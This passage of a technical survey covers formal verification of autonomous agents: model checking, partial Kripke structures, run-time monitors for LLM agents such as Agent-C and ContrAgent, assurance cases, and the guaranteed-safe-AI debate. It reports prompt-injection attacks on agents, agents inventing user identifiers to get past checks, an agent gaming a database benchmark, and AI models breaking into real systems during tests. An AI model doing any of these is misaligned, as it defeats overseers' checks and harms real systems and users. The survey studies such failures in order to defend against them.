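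The researchers translated the monitors and decision rules into a model for the model checker nuXmv. Because the model includes the monitors, the check also covers errors in the thresholds that turn a battery reading into "low" or "critical". AJPF usually starts from the simplified values and would not detect such an error.

Dinh and Holvoet require, for example, that the drone land only at its landing site, fly only after receiving permission, and eventually visit every inspection point. The checker tests whether each requirement holds on every run that satisfies the assumptions, which corresponds to the formula "assumptions → requirement".

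Some assumptions describe physical effects, for example that the drone changes position only when it is in the air and carrying out a movement action. Others concern the operator. The drone is guaranteed to visit every point only if the operator configures and starts the mission and never aborts it. The researchers did not think of all the assumptions in advance. When nuXmv found a counterexample, they examined it and added an assumption if the run was unrealistic. Some counterexamples revealed failures they had not considered during design.

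NuXmv verified each requirement within a few seconds, whether distances were real numbers or whole numbers in a limited range. Using real numbers models the physical drone more closely, but the check may miss some violations. The whole-number check is complete for its coarser model.

An error in an assumption can make a proof worthless. Dinh and Holvoet wanted to state that the drone is eventually free of obstructions, but their formula, as printed, requires the drone always to have a point left to visit and always to get closer to it. This is impossible with whole-number distances, which cannot shrink forever. No run would satisfy the assumptions, so the checker would accept any requirement. Dinh and Holvoet probably meant that *if* the drone is flying towards a point, it gets closer.

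Even the corrected formula would not guarantee arrival if distances are real numbers, because the drone could halve its remaining distance at every step and never reach the point. A search for counterexamples that repeat a loop would miss this run because the distance never repeats.

### Unknown inputs and undecided facts

The AJPF and drone studies both begin by allowing many possible inputs and then add assumptions to exclude some of them. Safety requirements may need few assumptions, because a well-written agent can avoid a bad decision whatever it perceives. Requirements that something eventually happens usually need more. For example, a satellite cannot reach its position if it never receives a flight plan, and a drone cannot finish a mission if the operator never starts it.

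A third option is to estimate how likely each input is, as in the aircraft example. Izzo (2017), in *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots*, did this for a simulated vessel that finds and destroys sea mines. The agent program includes probabilities for events in its surroundings, and a tool automatically translates the program into a Prism model. This approach gives more detailed answers, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

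In all these studies the agent's design is complete, and only its inputs are uncertain. Suppose instead that the designer of the drone has not decided whether it should land at once or fly home when its radio link, which it cannot control, deteriorates. The drone is required to land only at the landing site.

| How the designer models it | Verdict | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| the link may deteriorate at any time, and the response is unknown | unknown | flying home satisfies the requirement, and landing at once may violate it |
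| the link may deteriorate at any time, and the drone may respond either way | false | some response violates the requirement, but not that the other satisfies it |
| the quality of the link is marked as unknown | unknown | the requirement holds if the link never deteriorates, which the designer cannot guarantee |

The model in the first row is appropriate because it lets the inputs vary and marks only the undecided response as unknown. Ordinary tools can check it in two runs, since varying inputs are just additional transitions. None of the case studies combines varying inputs with an unknown response in this way.

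MAPmAKER deals with a different kind of unknown, such as whether a passage is blocked. Nobody can choose the answer, but it stays the same during the mission and a robot can discover it, so it makes sense to try a possible plan and replan if it fails. This would not work for a radio link that may be good on one attempt and bad on the next.

### Use in practice

None of these studies reports a deployed agent designed with partial Kripke structures. The pylon-inspection software ran on a real drone, but its design was complete when Dinh and Holvoet checked it. MAPmAKER uses a related kind of partial model, but it was evaluated only in simulation.

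Ordinary model checking is common in robotics research. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024 and found that 130 used it. In 117 papers the researchers described the system with states and transitions, and in 90 they wrote the requirements in temporal logic. The survey has no category for partial or three-valued models, so it does not show how many of these papers used them.

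*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports on a workshop that brought together researchers in formal methods with researchers in agents and robotics. According to the report, the agent and robotics researchers are often not fully aware of the benefits of formal methods or of the latest techniques.

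## Temporal-logic checks on agents built on language models

A checker such as AJPF can explore a rule-based agent because the agent's rules form a short program. An agent built on a language model has no such rules. The model receives text, such as a user's request and the results of earlier steps, and produces text in response. Ordinary software around the model searches this output for tool calls, which are requests to run a program, for example to send an email. The software carries out the calls and adds the results to the model's next input.

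Engineers can describe this surrounding software as a finite state machine. The model can include the workflow (which step may follow which), the tools available at each step, and the points where a person must give approval. If the language model writes a plan before it acts, engineers can model the plan too. They leave out the network's computation because it has too many possible inputs and internal states to explore.

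Temporal-logic checks on these agents usually allow the language model to output anything the software would accept. AgentVerify, a method described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), treats the language model as a nondeterministic "oracle" inside a state machine and checks LTL requirements on memory, tool calls and human approval. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) does the same with human decisions, random numbers, clock times and the order in which agents make proposals. A safety requirement proved for such a model holds whatever the language model outputs, provided the software behaves as modelled. But the proof covers only which actions happen and in what order, so it cannot rule out an agent sending an email that contains a false statement.

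### A mail agent

An agent that answers email might have three states: WAIT, DRAFT and SEND. In DRAFT, a language model writes a reply. From WAIT the agent can stay or go to DRAFT, from DRAFT it goes to SEND, and from SEND it returns to WAIT. The proposition *send* is true only in SEND. The proposition *approved* means that a person approves the reply during the current step, and is false in WAIT and SEND.

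The agent must not send a reply before someone has approved it. Since SEND always comes directly after DRAFT, the designer can write this requirement as G((X send) → approved), which means that whenever the next step is to send, `approved` must be true in the current step.

Suppose the designer has not decided whether DRAFT includes approval, so *approved* is unknown there. On the run that repeats WAIT, DRAFT, SEND, the implication has the value max(false, ?) = ? in DRAFT and is true in the other two states. The verdict is therefore unknown, which is correct because the requirement holds if the designer includes approval and fails otherwise.

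Suppose the designer's finished instructions require the language model to request approval "if the message is sensitive". The model will request it for some emails and not others. The designer must therefore split DRAFT into DRAFT-ASK, where *approved* is true, and DRAFT-SKIP, where it is false, and let the agent enter either one from WAIT. The settled values alone show that the run that repeats WAIT, DRAFT-SKIP, SEND violates the requirement, so the verdict is false.

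Marking *approved* as unknown in this second case would repeat the mistake described earlier and give too favourable an answer. The designer could later set the value to true and obtain a proof, even though the real agent still sent some emails without approval.

The designer can repair the design by taking the choice away from the language model. After DRAFT, the software enters a REVIEW state and waits for a person. If the person agrees, the software enters an APPROVED state, the only state that leads to SEND. If not, it returns to DRAFT.

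| Who determines whether a reply gets approval | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| the designer, at a later date | one DRAFT state with *approved* unknown | unknown |
| the language model, for each email | two DRAFT states, one with approval and one without | false |
| software that blocks sending until a person agrees | REVIEW and APPROVED states between DRAFT and SEND | true |

The last verdict applies to the real agent only if the agent has no other way to send email, such as a command line, and nothing can change the reply after the person approves it.

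### When researchers apply the checks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* surveys 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and groups them by when the check takes place. Temporal logic is the most common formal method, used in 13 of the studies.

| Time of the check | Studies | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| before execution | 15 | can cover every path and stop a bad plan before it starts | usually needs a complete, finite plan or workflow |
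| during execution | 8 | works even if the agent changes its plan | cannot examine actions the agent has not yet proposed |
| after execution | 6 | helps with audits and later improvements | comes too late to prevent harm |

The other nine studies are not tied to a particular time of checking. According to the survey, systems that verify plans typically handle only 5 to 30 actions, while some software-engineering tasks may take hundreds.

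### Checking workflows and plans before execution

Many developers build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, which represent the workflow as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from the agent's code, so the developer does not have to write a separate model. In one example, an email agent's developer forgot to connect a drafting step to the sending step, so ordinary emails would silently stop at the draft stage. The tool finds the dead end and prints the path to it.

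Agentproof can also check whether the agent could use a dangerous tool without human approval. It removes every approval step from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the dangerous tool, some path avoids approval. Agentproof treats every edge in the graph as a step the agent might take, so it handles the language model's choices correctly, as in the split version of the mail agent.

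However, this path search is optional, and the basic check only tests whether the graph contains an approval step anywhere. Even the path search does not check the reviewer's answer. It would accept a workflow that sends the email after the reviewer says no, because every path still passes through the approval step.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had built themselves. It found structural defects in 27% of them and violations of a human-approval policy in 55%. The researchers point out that these figures do not show how common such faults are in real agents. The more useful result is that checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

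Other agents write a new plan for every task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such plans before the agent calls any tool. It extends CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan as a simple Python program, using only the user's request. A separate language model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

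CaMeLoT adds four steps:

1. It turns the program into a state machine. Where the program branches or loops, the model allows every path.
2. It labels each state with the tool the plan calls there, the tools it has already called, and whether the data passed to the tool come from a trusted source.
3. The model checker nuXmv checks the rules, which are in CTL but mostly of a kind that LTL can also express.
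4. If a rule fails, CaMeLoT describes the counterexample in words and asks the language model to repair the plan.

For example, a plan might have the agent read messages from a chat channel, use the second language model to find Bob's address in them, and write to that address. An attacker could have planted a false address in the channel, so the plan breaks the rule that the agent may write only to trusted recipients.

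The researchers also tested seven rules for an agent that investigates security alerts. For each rule, they altered a safe plan by hand to break the rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven altered plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which examines one tool call at a time, rejected one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to handle, so the comparison shows what temporal rules can express but does not measure how often they help.

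One of these rules requires the agent to get human approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, but the formula only tests whether the plan has *requested* approval. The published safe plan requests approval and then disconnects the computer without looking at the answer. Unless the request tool itself halts the plan after a refusal, the plan will disconnect the computer even if the person says no, and still satisfy the formula. CaMeLoT would have difficulty checking the answer, because its model omits the conditions that determine which branch the program takes.

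A plan in ordinary English must be translated before a model checker can process it. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models translate plans into Kripke structures and the plans' goals into LTL. NuSMV then checked whether each plan reached its goal. For comparison, the researchers also asked the same language models whether the plans were valid.

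| | Accuracy with model checking | Plans with no usable translation | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

The model-checking figures exclude plans without a usable translation. Ramani and colleagues call these plans "unknown", meaning a technical failure rather than an undecided fact. Counting them as errors lowers GPT-5's accuracy to about 89%. Direct judgement was therefore more accurate for both models, and for GPT-5 it also took a third as long. Newer models may translate better.

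People can catch some translation errors. In *VeriPlan* (2025), the user confirms the rules and says how strict they are. The tool then checks the language model's plan against the rules and reports violations to the user and the model. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 12-person study found that model checking improved plan quality and user satisfaction.

### Enforcing rules during execution

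A run-time monitor checks each tool call before the software carries it out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such monitor, Agent-C. Under one of its rules, the agent may look up an order only after confirming the user's identity, and only if the order belongs to that user. Agent-C passes the rules, the calls so far and the proposed call to the solver Z3. If no continuation could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call and has the language model generate another.

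The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. With GPT-5, the agent followed the rules in 100% of tasks, up from 83.7%. The 100% is close to automatic, because Agent-C never issues a call that breaks the encoded rules. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule is more informative, and it rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 11.3% to 42.1% on the retail tasks.

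*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which uses a version of LTL for finite runs. Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must provide if the assumption holds. The researchers tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each field. All four versions of the agent used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

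| How the agent learned or followed the procedure | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no procedure supplied | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| another language model judged each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The advantage was largest for complicated procedures. With ten or more constraints, the agent that had the procedure in its prompt completed 18% of the permitted tasks, while ContrAgent completed at least 77%. With a weaker language model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%.

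The test favoured ContrAgent in one respect, because the benchmark supplies each procedure as a structured set of constraints, which the researchers converted into contracts. Ordinary policy documents are less precise. Xiao and Liu also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent is based on.

A monitor of tool calls also cannot stop harm that involves no tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 language models, and their contracts reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks the contracts missed contained no harmful call, and some only distracted the agent from its task or changed what it told the user.

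Blocking harmful calls may also leave the agent unable to finish its work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, partly because they kept inventing user identifiers to get past the checks. Agent-C did much better on the same benchmark, even with a small model, possibly because it makes the language model generate a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one. However, the two studies used different models and rules, so comparing them does not establish the cause.

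### A third value that means "not yet decided"

A monitor has to check a run before it ends. Agent-C allows a call as long as some continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. Requiring every continuation to satisfy them would block almost every call, because nearly any run could break a rule later.

Xiao and colleagues distinguish four possible results for a rule after the events so far:

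| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| permanently true | every continuation satisfies the rule |
| permanently false | every continuation violates the rule |
| currently true | the rule holds if the run stops now, but a later event could break it |
| currently false | the rule fails if the run stops now, but a later event could satisfy it |

ContrAgent reduces these to three values for each contract. FAIL means the guarantee is permanently false, and IDLE means the assumption is permanently false, so the agent no longer has to meet the guarantee. In all other cases the value is ACTIVE, which means "not yet decided".

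Suppose the mail agent must eventually answer every request, written G(request → F reply). The rule becomes currently false when a request arrives and currently true when the agent replies. Another request may follow, so the contract stays ACTIVE throughout. Because the rule is a liveness property, the monitor never blocks a call for violating it. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unanswered request. If the agent still does not reply, the final value is FAIL.

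When a check returns ACTIVE, the design and the rule are complete and further events settle the result, whereas the designer settles an "unknown" in a partial Kripke structure by making a decision. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) uses Kleene's rules but gives the third value a different meaning: a step in a robot's program is still running.

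Monitors can also be slow to detect a failure that has become inevitable, much as the three-valued semantics sometimes returns "unknown" when every completion gives the same answer. For each rule, ContrAgent keeps a formula that describes what remains to be satisfied and simplifies it after every event, instead of constructing the full automaton. Xiao and colleagues note that this method never reports a false violation but may report a real one late.

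For example, a contract for the mail agent might require it to eventually send every draft and to send nothing after a rejection. Once a person rejects a draft, the remaining formula includes F send ∧ G ¬send, which no continuation can satisfy. A monitor that simplifies each half separately would not detect the contradiction until the agent tried to send the draft or the session ended.

*VIGIL* (2026) also enforces temporal rules on an agent's tool calls, using a solver for each decision. Its rules apply to finite runs, so a solver can expand a safety rule into a formula without temporal operators.

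### When probabilities are needed

The split mail agent violates its requirement even if the language model skips approval only once in a million emails. LTL model checking shows that a violation is possible but not how likely it is. A designer needs probabilities to compare two language models or to decide whether a small failure rate is acceptable.

Even a small error rate can make a violation likely over many actions. If the language model has a 1% chance of skipping approval for each email, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 emails goes out without approval is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

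Probabilities can also give a more useful answer for liveness properties. Suppose a person reviews every draft and the language model rewrites it after each rejection. The design fails the LTL requirement that the agent eventually sends the reply, because the person could reject every version. But if each new version has at least a 10% chance of approval, the probability of endless rejection is zero.

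*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain (a state machine with a probability for each transition) from earlier runs. During a new run, it estimates the risk of a violation and warns if the risk is too high. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents completed 80% of their tasks. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms. AgentGuard instead learns its model while the agent is running and checks it with a probabilistic model checker.

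ProbGuard is the only probabilistic method among the survey's 38 studies, and its developers tested it in only two fields. Past frequencies may also be misleading, because a language model that asks for approval on 99% of ordinary emails might never ask when an attacker wrote the email, and its behaviour may change after an update. If attacks are a concern, the designer should assume the language model could make any available choice and check every possibility.

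### The case for and against partial models

No published study appears to have applied partial Kripke structures to agents built on language models. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* has no category for partial or three-valued models in its classification. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a later check found at least ten relevant studies that the survey had missed.

CaMeLoT provides the best argument for trying partial Kripke structures. Before a plan runs, the system often cannot determine whether a piece of data is trustworthy. The description of a calendar event, for example, is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but CaMeLoT generally cannot determine who wrote it. It treats all such data as untrusted, which amounts to running only the pessimistic half of the two-run method. A failed check therefore does not show whether the plan will certainly break a rule or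 will break it only if someone else wrote the description.

An optimistic run would separate these cases. If the plan failed that run too, CaMeLoT could reject it. Otherwise the agent could start the plan, and CaMeL would check the author at run time, as it already does. "Unknown" suits this case because the event has one author, though the designer cannot choose who it is. If the plan loops over several events with different authors, the model must let the value vary between events.

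The published results suggest this could matter. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks without attacks. CaMeL accepted the plans for 49 tasks and completed them as intended, but CaMeLoT rejected its plans for seven of those tasks. Six of the seven were office tasks, where trust often depends on facts available only at run time. The researchers do not analyse the seven cases individually, so some rejections may have had other causes.

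The extra run would add little overhead compared with executing the plan. It would also be exact for typical rules, such as "the agent must not send money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source", because each proposition occurs in only one polarity. The main drawback is that CaMeL might stop a plan after the agent has done something irreversible. Designers could avoid this by rejecting "unknown" plans that include irreversible actions.

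Partial models could also help developers who have not finished a workflow, as in the first version of the mail agent. The benefit is smaller here because workflow checks are fast. A developer with four undecided yes-or-no facts could run Agentproof on all sixteen versions in less than 16 seconds. A partial model would save noticeable time only with many more open decisions. A topological proof could still show which parts of the workflow the developer must not change, but TOrPEDO has extracted such proofs only from small designs.

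The strongest argument against partial models is that most of the uncertainty in these agents comes from the language model's choices at run time, and "unknown" is the wrong value for those choices. Developers who think of language models as unpredictable could easily assign it anyway.

Partial models are therefore worth testing for facts that stay fixed throughout a run, but not for the language model's own decisions. CaMeLoT would be a good place to start. Researchers could add the optimistic run and count how many of the seven rejected plans it would allow, and how many of those CaMeL would later have to stop.

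## What a partial check contributes to an assurance case

An organisation that wants to deploy an agent usually has to convince others, such as customers, managers or a regulator, that the agent is acceptable. In safety-critical industries, engineers often do this with an assurance case, which *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) defines as a structured argument that presents and supports claims about a system's behaviour. A model checker can supply evidence for one step of this argument, but the other steps need other methods.

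### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case begins with a broad claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe for cleaning offices at night". Engineers break it into narrower claims until evidence such as a test result or a proof can support each one directly. An assurance case for a safety-critical system is also called a safety case. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) cites a published case whose main claim is that a block of northern European airspace is acceptably safe under international and European requirements.

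Most of the evidence for an assurance case is outside the case document. According to *ACCESS* (2024), the case refers to requirements, designs and safety analyses, so a reviewer has to follow each reference and check the material it points to.

Suppose the designer of the vacuum-cleaner robot claims that it draws dust only at the cleaning site. The argument needs five statements:

1. Requirement φ1 expresses what the people responsible for the robot want.
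2. The state machine covers everything the robot's control software may decide to do.
3. The state machine satisfies φ1.
4. The assumptions about sensors and surroundings hold wherever the robot will work.
5. The finished robot follows the design.

A model checker can establish only the third.

Engineers add to an assurance case throughout a system's life, starting with evidence from requirements and design, then results from implementation and testing, and finally data from the system in use. A check on a partial design can support or refute the third statement at the design stage, while the designer can still change the robot easily.

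Early evidence can go out of date, however. Gacek and colleagues warn that changes to a model during development can leave the assurance case inconsistent with the design. Their tool generates the case from an architecture model, a set of logical rules and the results of other formal analyses, so engineers can regenerate it after a change.

A topological proof could help with the same problem, because it lists the parts of the design on which a verdict depends. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping a versioned assurance argument that records its assumptions, its approved scope, the people responsible and the conditions that would invalidate it. The clauses of a definitive proof can serve as such conditions, since a re-check shows whether a revision has broken any of them.

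Researchers have already connected verification tools to assurance cases for complete designs. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) does so in four case studies. In the first two, the model checkers PRISM and FDR produce evidence for a mail-delivery robot and a high-voltage controller. In the third, the theorem prover Isabelle shows that an underwater vehicle's software cannot deadlock. The fourth covers a larger model of a maintenance robot. One aim is to check every formalised requirement and include every result in the assurance argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) refers to a similar tool, the PRISM2GSN plug-in, which turns specifications and verification results into argument models in a standard notation.

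### What each verdict adds to the argument

The claims and obligations in the table follow from the definitions of the verdicts. Nobody appears to have tested this use of partial models on a real assurance case.

| Verdict | Claim it supports | Obligation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| true | the design satisfies the requirement however the designer settles the unknown values | keep the parts of the design that the proof fixes, or check again |
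| false | the design violates the requirement however the designer settles the unknown values | revise the design, or change the requirement and justify the change |
| unknown | the settled values alone do not violate the requirement | record a condition on later decisions and check again once the designer has made them |

An unknown verdict is the easiest to misuse. The designer will not choose a completion at random, so the fact that twelve of the robot's sixteen completions satisfy φ1 does not mean that φ1 has a 75% chance of holding. A possible proof also does not support the claim that the robot satisfies φ1.

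The designer can use the possible counterexample to identify the condition to record. For φ1, the finished design must not combine a true *suck* with a false *reached* in MOVING. For φ4, *suck* must be false in MOVING. The record of each condition should include who will make the decision and the stage by which it is due.

Listing the conditions together can also reveal conflicts that separate verdicts do not show, such as the one described earlier between φ4 and the possible fifth requirement.

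A single counterexample may not show the whole condition, because another run could violate the requirement through different values. The designer should so remove a condition from the list only when a new check returns true. If a condition concerns something a supplier controls, such as how quickly a sensor detects arrival, it becomes a requirement on the supplier's component and needs its own evidence.

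### Four gaps outside the model checker's reach

The other four statements in the robot's argument correspond to four ways in which a true verdict can mislead.

| Gap | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| between the requirement and what people want | φ4 lets the robot clean twice without moving in between | people judge example runs and unusual cases |
| between the model and the agent | the software has a maintenance mode that the state machine omits | engineers check the program itself or replay its recorded runs on the model |
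| between the assumptions and the surroundings | the sensor reports arrival too early | engineers test the assumptions before use and monitor them afterwards |
| between the design and the built system | a faulty switch leaves the suction on in IDLE | engineers test the built system against the design, or prove that the code follows it |

Krentsel and colleagues group such problems into a requirement gap, between people's intentions and the written requirements, and a model gap, between the modelled conditions and the real ones. In their main example, an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database, achieved about six times the throughput by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. The written requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values users supply, and the benchmark's values were unlike those real users would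 store.

They contrast these two gaps with an evaluation gap, in which a test accepts a program that violates the written requirements under the modelled conditions. A sound proof can close the evaluation gap but not the other two, because it covers only the requirements and conditions that somebody has written down.

Engineers can close all the gaps if the claim is narrow enough. An 8-bit adder must output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, and a model can include all 65,536 pairs. But a claim about timing, power consumption or heat would need a larger model. The vacuum-cleaner robot's decisions are almost as simple as the adder's function, but its surroundings are more complex.

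The requirement gap persists partly because people often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state a general rule. Someone may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first large one. Krentsel and colleagues recommend prototypes, examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and reviewers who look for ways to satisfy the requirements while defeating their purpose. In the experiments described earlier, people judged example runs more accurately than they wrote formulas, which supports part of this advice.

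Automatic translation does not yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies specification as the bottleneck in checking language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. Current models may do better, but people still have to decide whether the translated requirement is the one they want.

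Showing that the model matches the agent is harder for an unfinished design than for a finished one. A checker such as AJPF avoids a separate model by exploring the agent's program, but at the design stage there is no program. The designer should therefore treat the second statement in the argument as an open obligation and return to it once programmers have written the software. If a recorded run of the software does not match any run of the state machine, the model omits some of the software's behavior.

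*Verifying autonomous systems* recommends keeping the check of the agent separate from assumptions about its environment. Engineers first check the agent in an environment where anything can happen, then combine the result with statements about the real environment to derive properties of the whole system. If they change the agent, they repeat the first step, but if they learn more about the environment, they revise only the second. This suits a partial design because the unknown values belong to the agent and the assumptions about the environment are listed separately.

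*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which AI models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them anyway, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic also faults the models for disregarding evidence that the systems were real, but any safety argument that relied on isolation would have failed before the tests began.

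Krentsel and colleagues advise engineers to verify such isolation before a test and to build a monitor for each important assumption they can observe. A monitor can reveal a failed assumption before the system visibly breaks a requirement. Each alert needs a planned response, such as stopping the agent or switching to a simpler program.

The last gap concerns the built system. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover, where engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the code would not cause the landing software to fail. The result did not cover the physical process of landing or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so such a proof does not address the other 80% or so.

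Even a proof that covers the hardware applies only to the machine it describes. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that their machine has the same circuits, with no defects or hidden changes. The buyer of an online AI service cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), also treats this as an open problem and suggests adapting methods from supply-chain security and confidential computing, which protects data and programs while they are in use.

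### Standards and practice

Some safety standards already accept formal verification as evidence. DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they justify the method's soundness and their assumptions. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars first published in 2020, requires a safety case but gives developers considerable freedom in how they support it.

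A partial check can help developers prepare for approval under such standards, but approval applies to a finished product. Developers can therefore include an unknown verdict in interim versions of the assurance case but have to resolve it before the final version.

The claim that an agent makes sound decisions may also only partly satisfy a regulator. *Verifying autonomous systems* compares the agent to a person, who is regarded as acting safely if they consider all the available information and competently choose the option that seems safest. A model checker can provide evidence that an agent does this, but a regulator may still want to know how often the agent's information is wrong.

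Lack of training limits the use of formal methods more generally. In a 2020 survey by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 130 formal-methods experts chose it more often than any other obstacle to industrial use. The robotics workshop described earlier found a similar lack of awareness among researchers. Partial models would add to the training needed, because reviewers would have to understand what an unknown verdict does and does not support.

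### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Researchers disagree about how far formal guarantees can extend beyond software to the effects of AI systems on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most ambitious case for them. They propose that an advanced AI system should have three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
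- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it will not

They argue mainly that tests cannot cover everything an AI system might encounter. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. A driverless car may travel a million miles without an accident, but that result may no longer apply if other drivers later become more aggressive around it.

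They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. After engineers developed a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but it does not show that a proof is necessary. Dickson points out that structural engineers use models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail and do not treat these estimates as guarantees.

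Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers lie in a physical world that nobody can model precisely enough. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he says, a computer would have to simulate years of a virus's effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complex. Even with a perfect model, they would need detailed measurements of the body to start the simulation.

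In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that developers who use a world model still have to convince others that it matches reality. He would prefer them to study the possible threats directly. He also thinks a large neural network has far too many weights to verify. Proofs that treat the weights as exact real numbers would not help, because computers round them.

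Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, the guarantee is about 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand. The guarantee then accounts for possible errors in the model, but someone still has to justify the value of ε.

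Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A proof that works for every temperature below 50 then covers the actual temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes everything that can happen and possibly some things that can't.

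Ammann applies this idea to viruses. A computer would model small patches of a human cell's surface to check whether any protein made by the virus could help it enter the cell. It would reject any sequence that might allow entry, including some useful gene therapies. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson also mentions someone inserting dangerous DNA directly into a cell, which a test for viral entry would not rule out.

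Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives a more modest version of the DNA proposal. A board of experts would judge which sequences are safe and list them, and a DNA-synthesis machine would provably make only the sequences on that list. The proof would cover whether the machine keeps to the list, not whether the listed sequences are safe. A partial Kripke structure can support similar claims about, for example, whether an agent can send an email without approval.

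Ammann considers the method suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, which people understand well, but unsuitable for chatbots, because nobody can formally define safe conversation in general. For long tasks, she suggests proving only that an advanced controller will stay in conditions from which a simpler backup can recover. Engineers can verify this over a few steps at a time, which also limits the error from an imperfect model.

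In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds still doubted that researchers could build overapproximations that are both sound and informative, and complained that no demonstration existed. He also argued that monitoring a system during use would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. But the guarantee depends on the world model, so it makes sense to monitor whether the model still matches the world. His objection is stronger against the word "guaranteed", which can lead people to overlook this dependence on the model.

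*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a further objection about agents that learn. It argues that Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal verifies a fixed combination of model and behaviour, so an agent with a mistaken model of the world could still settle into harmful behaviour as it interacts with its surroundings. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to address this by having agents learn models that engineers can analyse formally, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. It does not present a tested system for general use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority but notes that they remain hard to build.

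### Cheaper proofs and the cost of modelling

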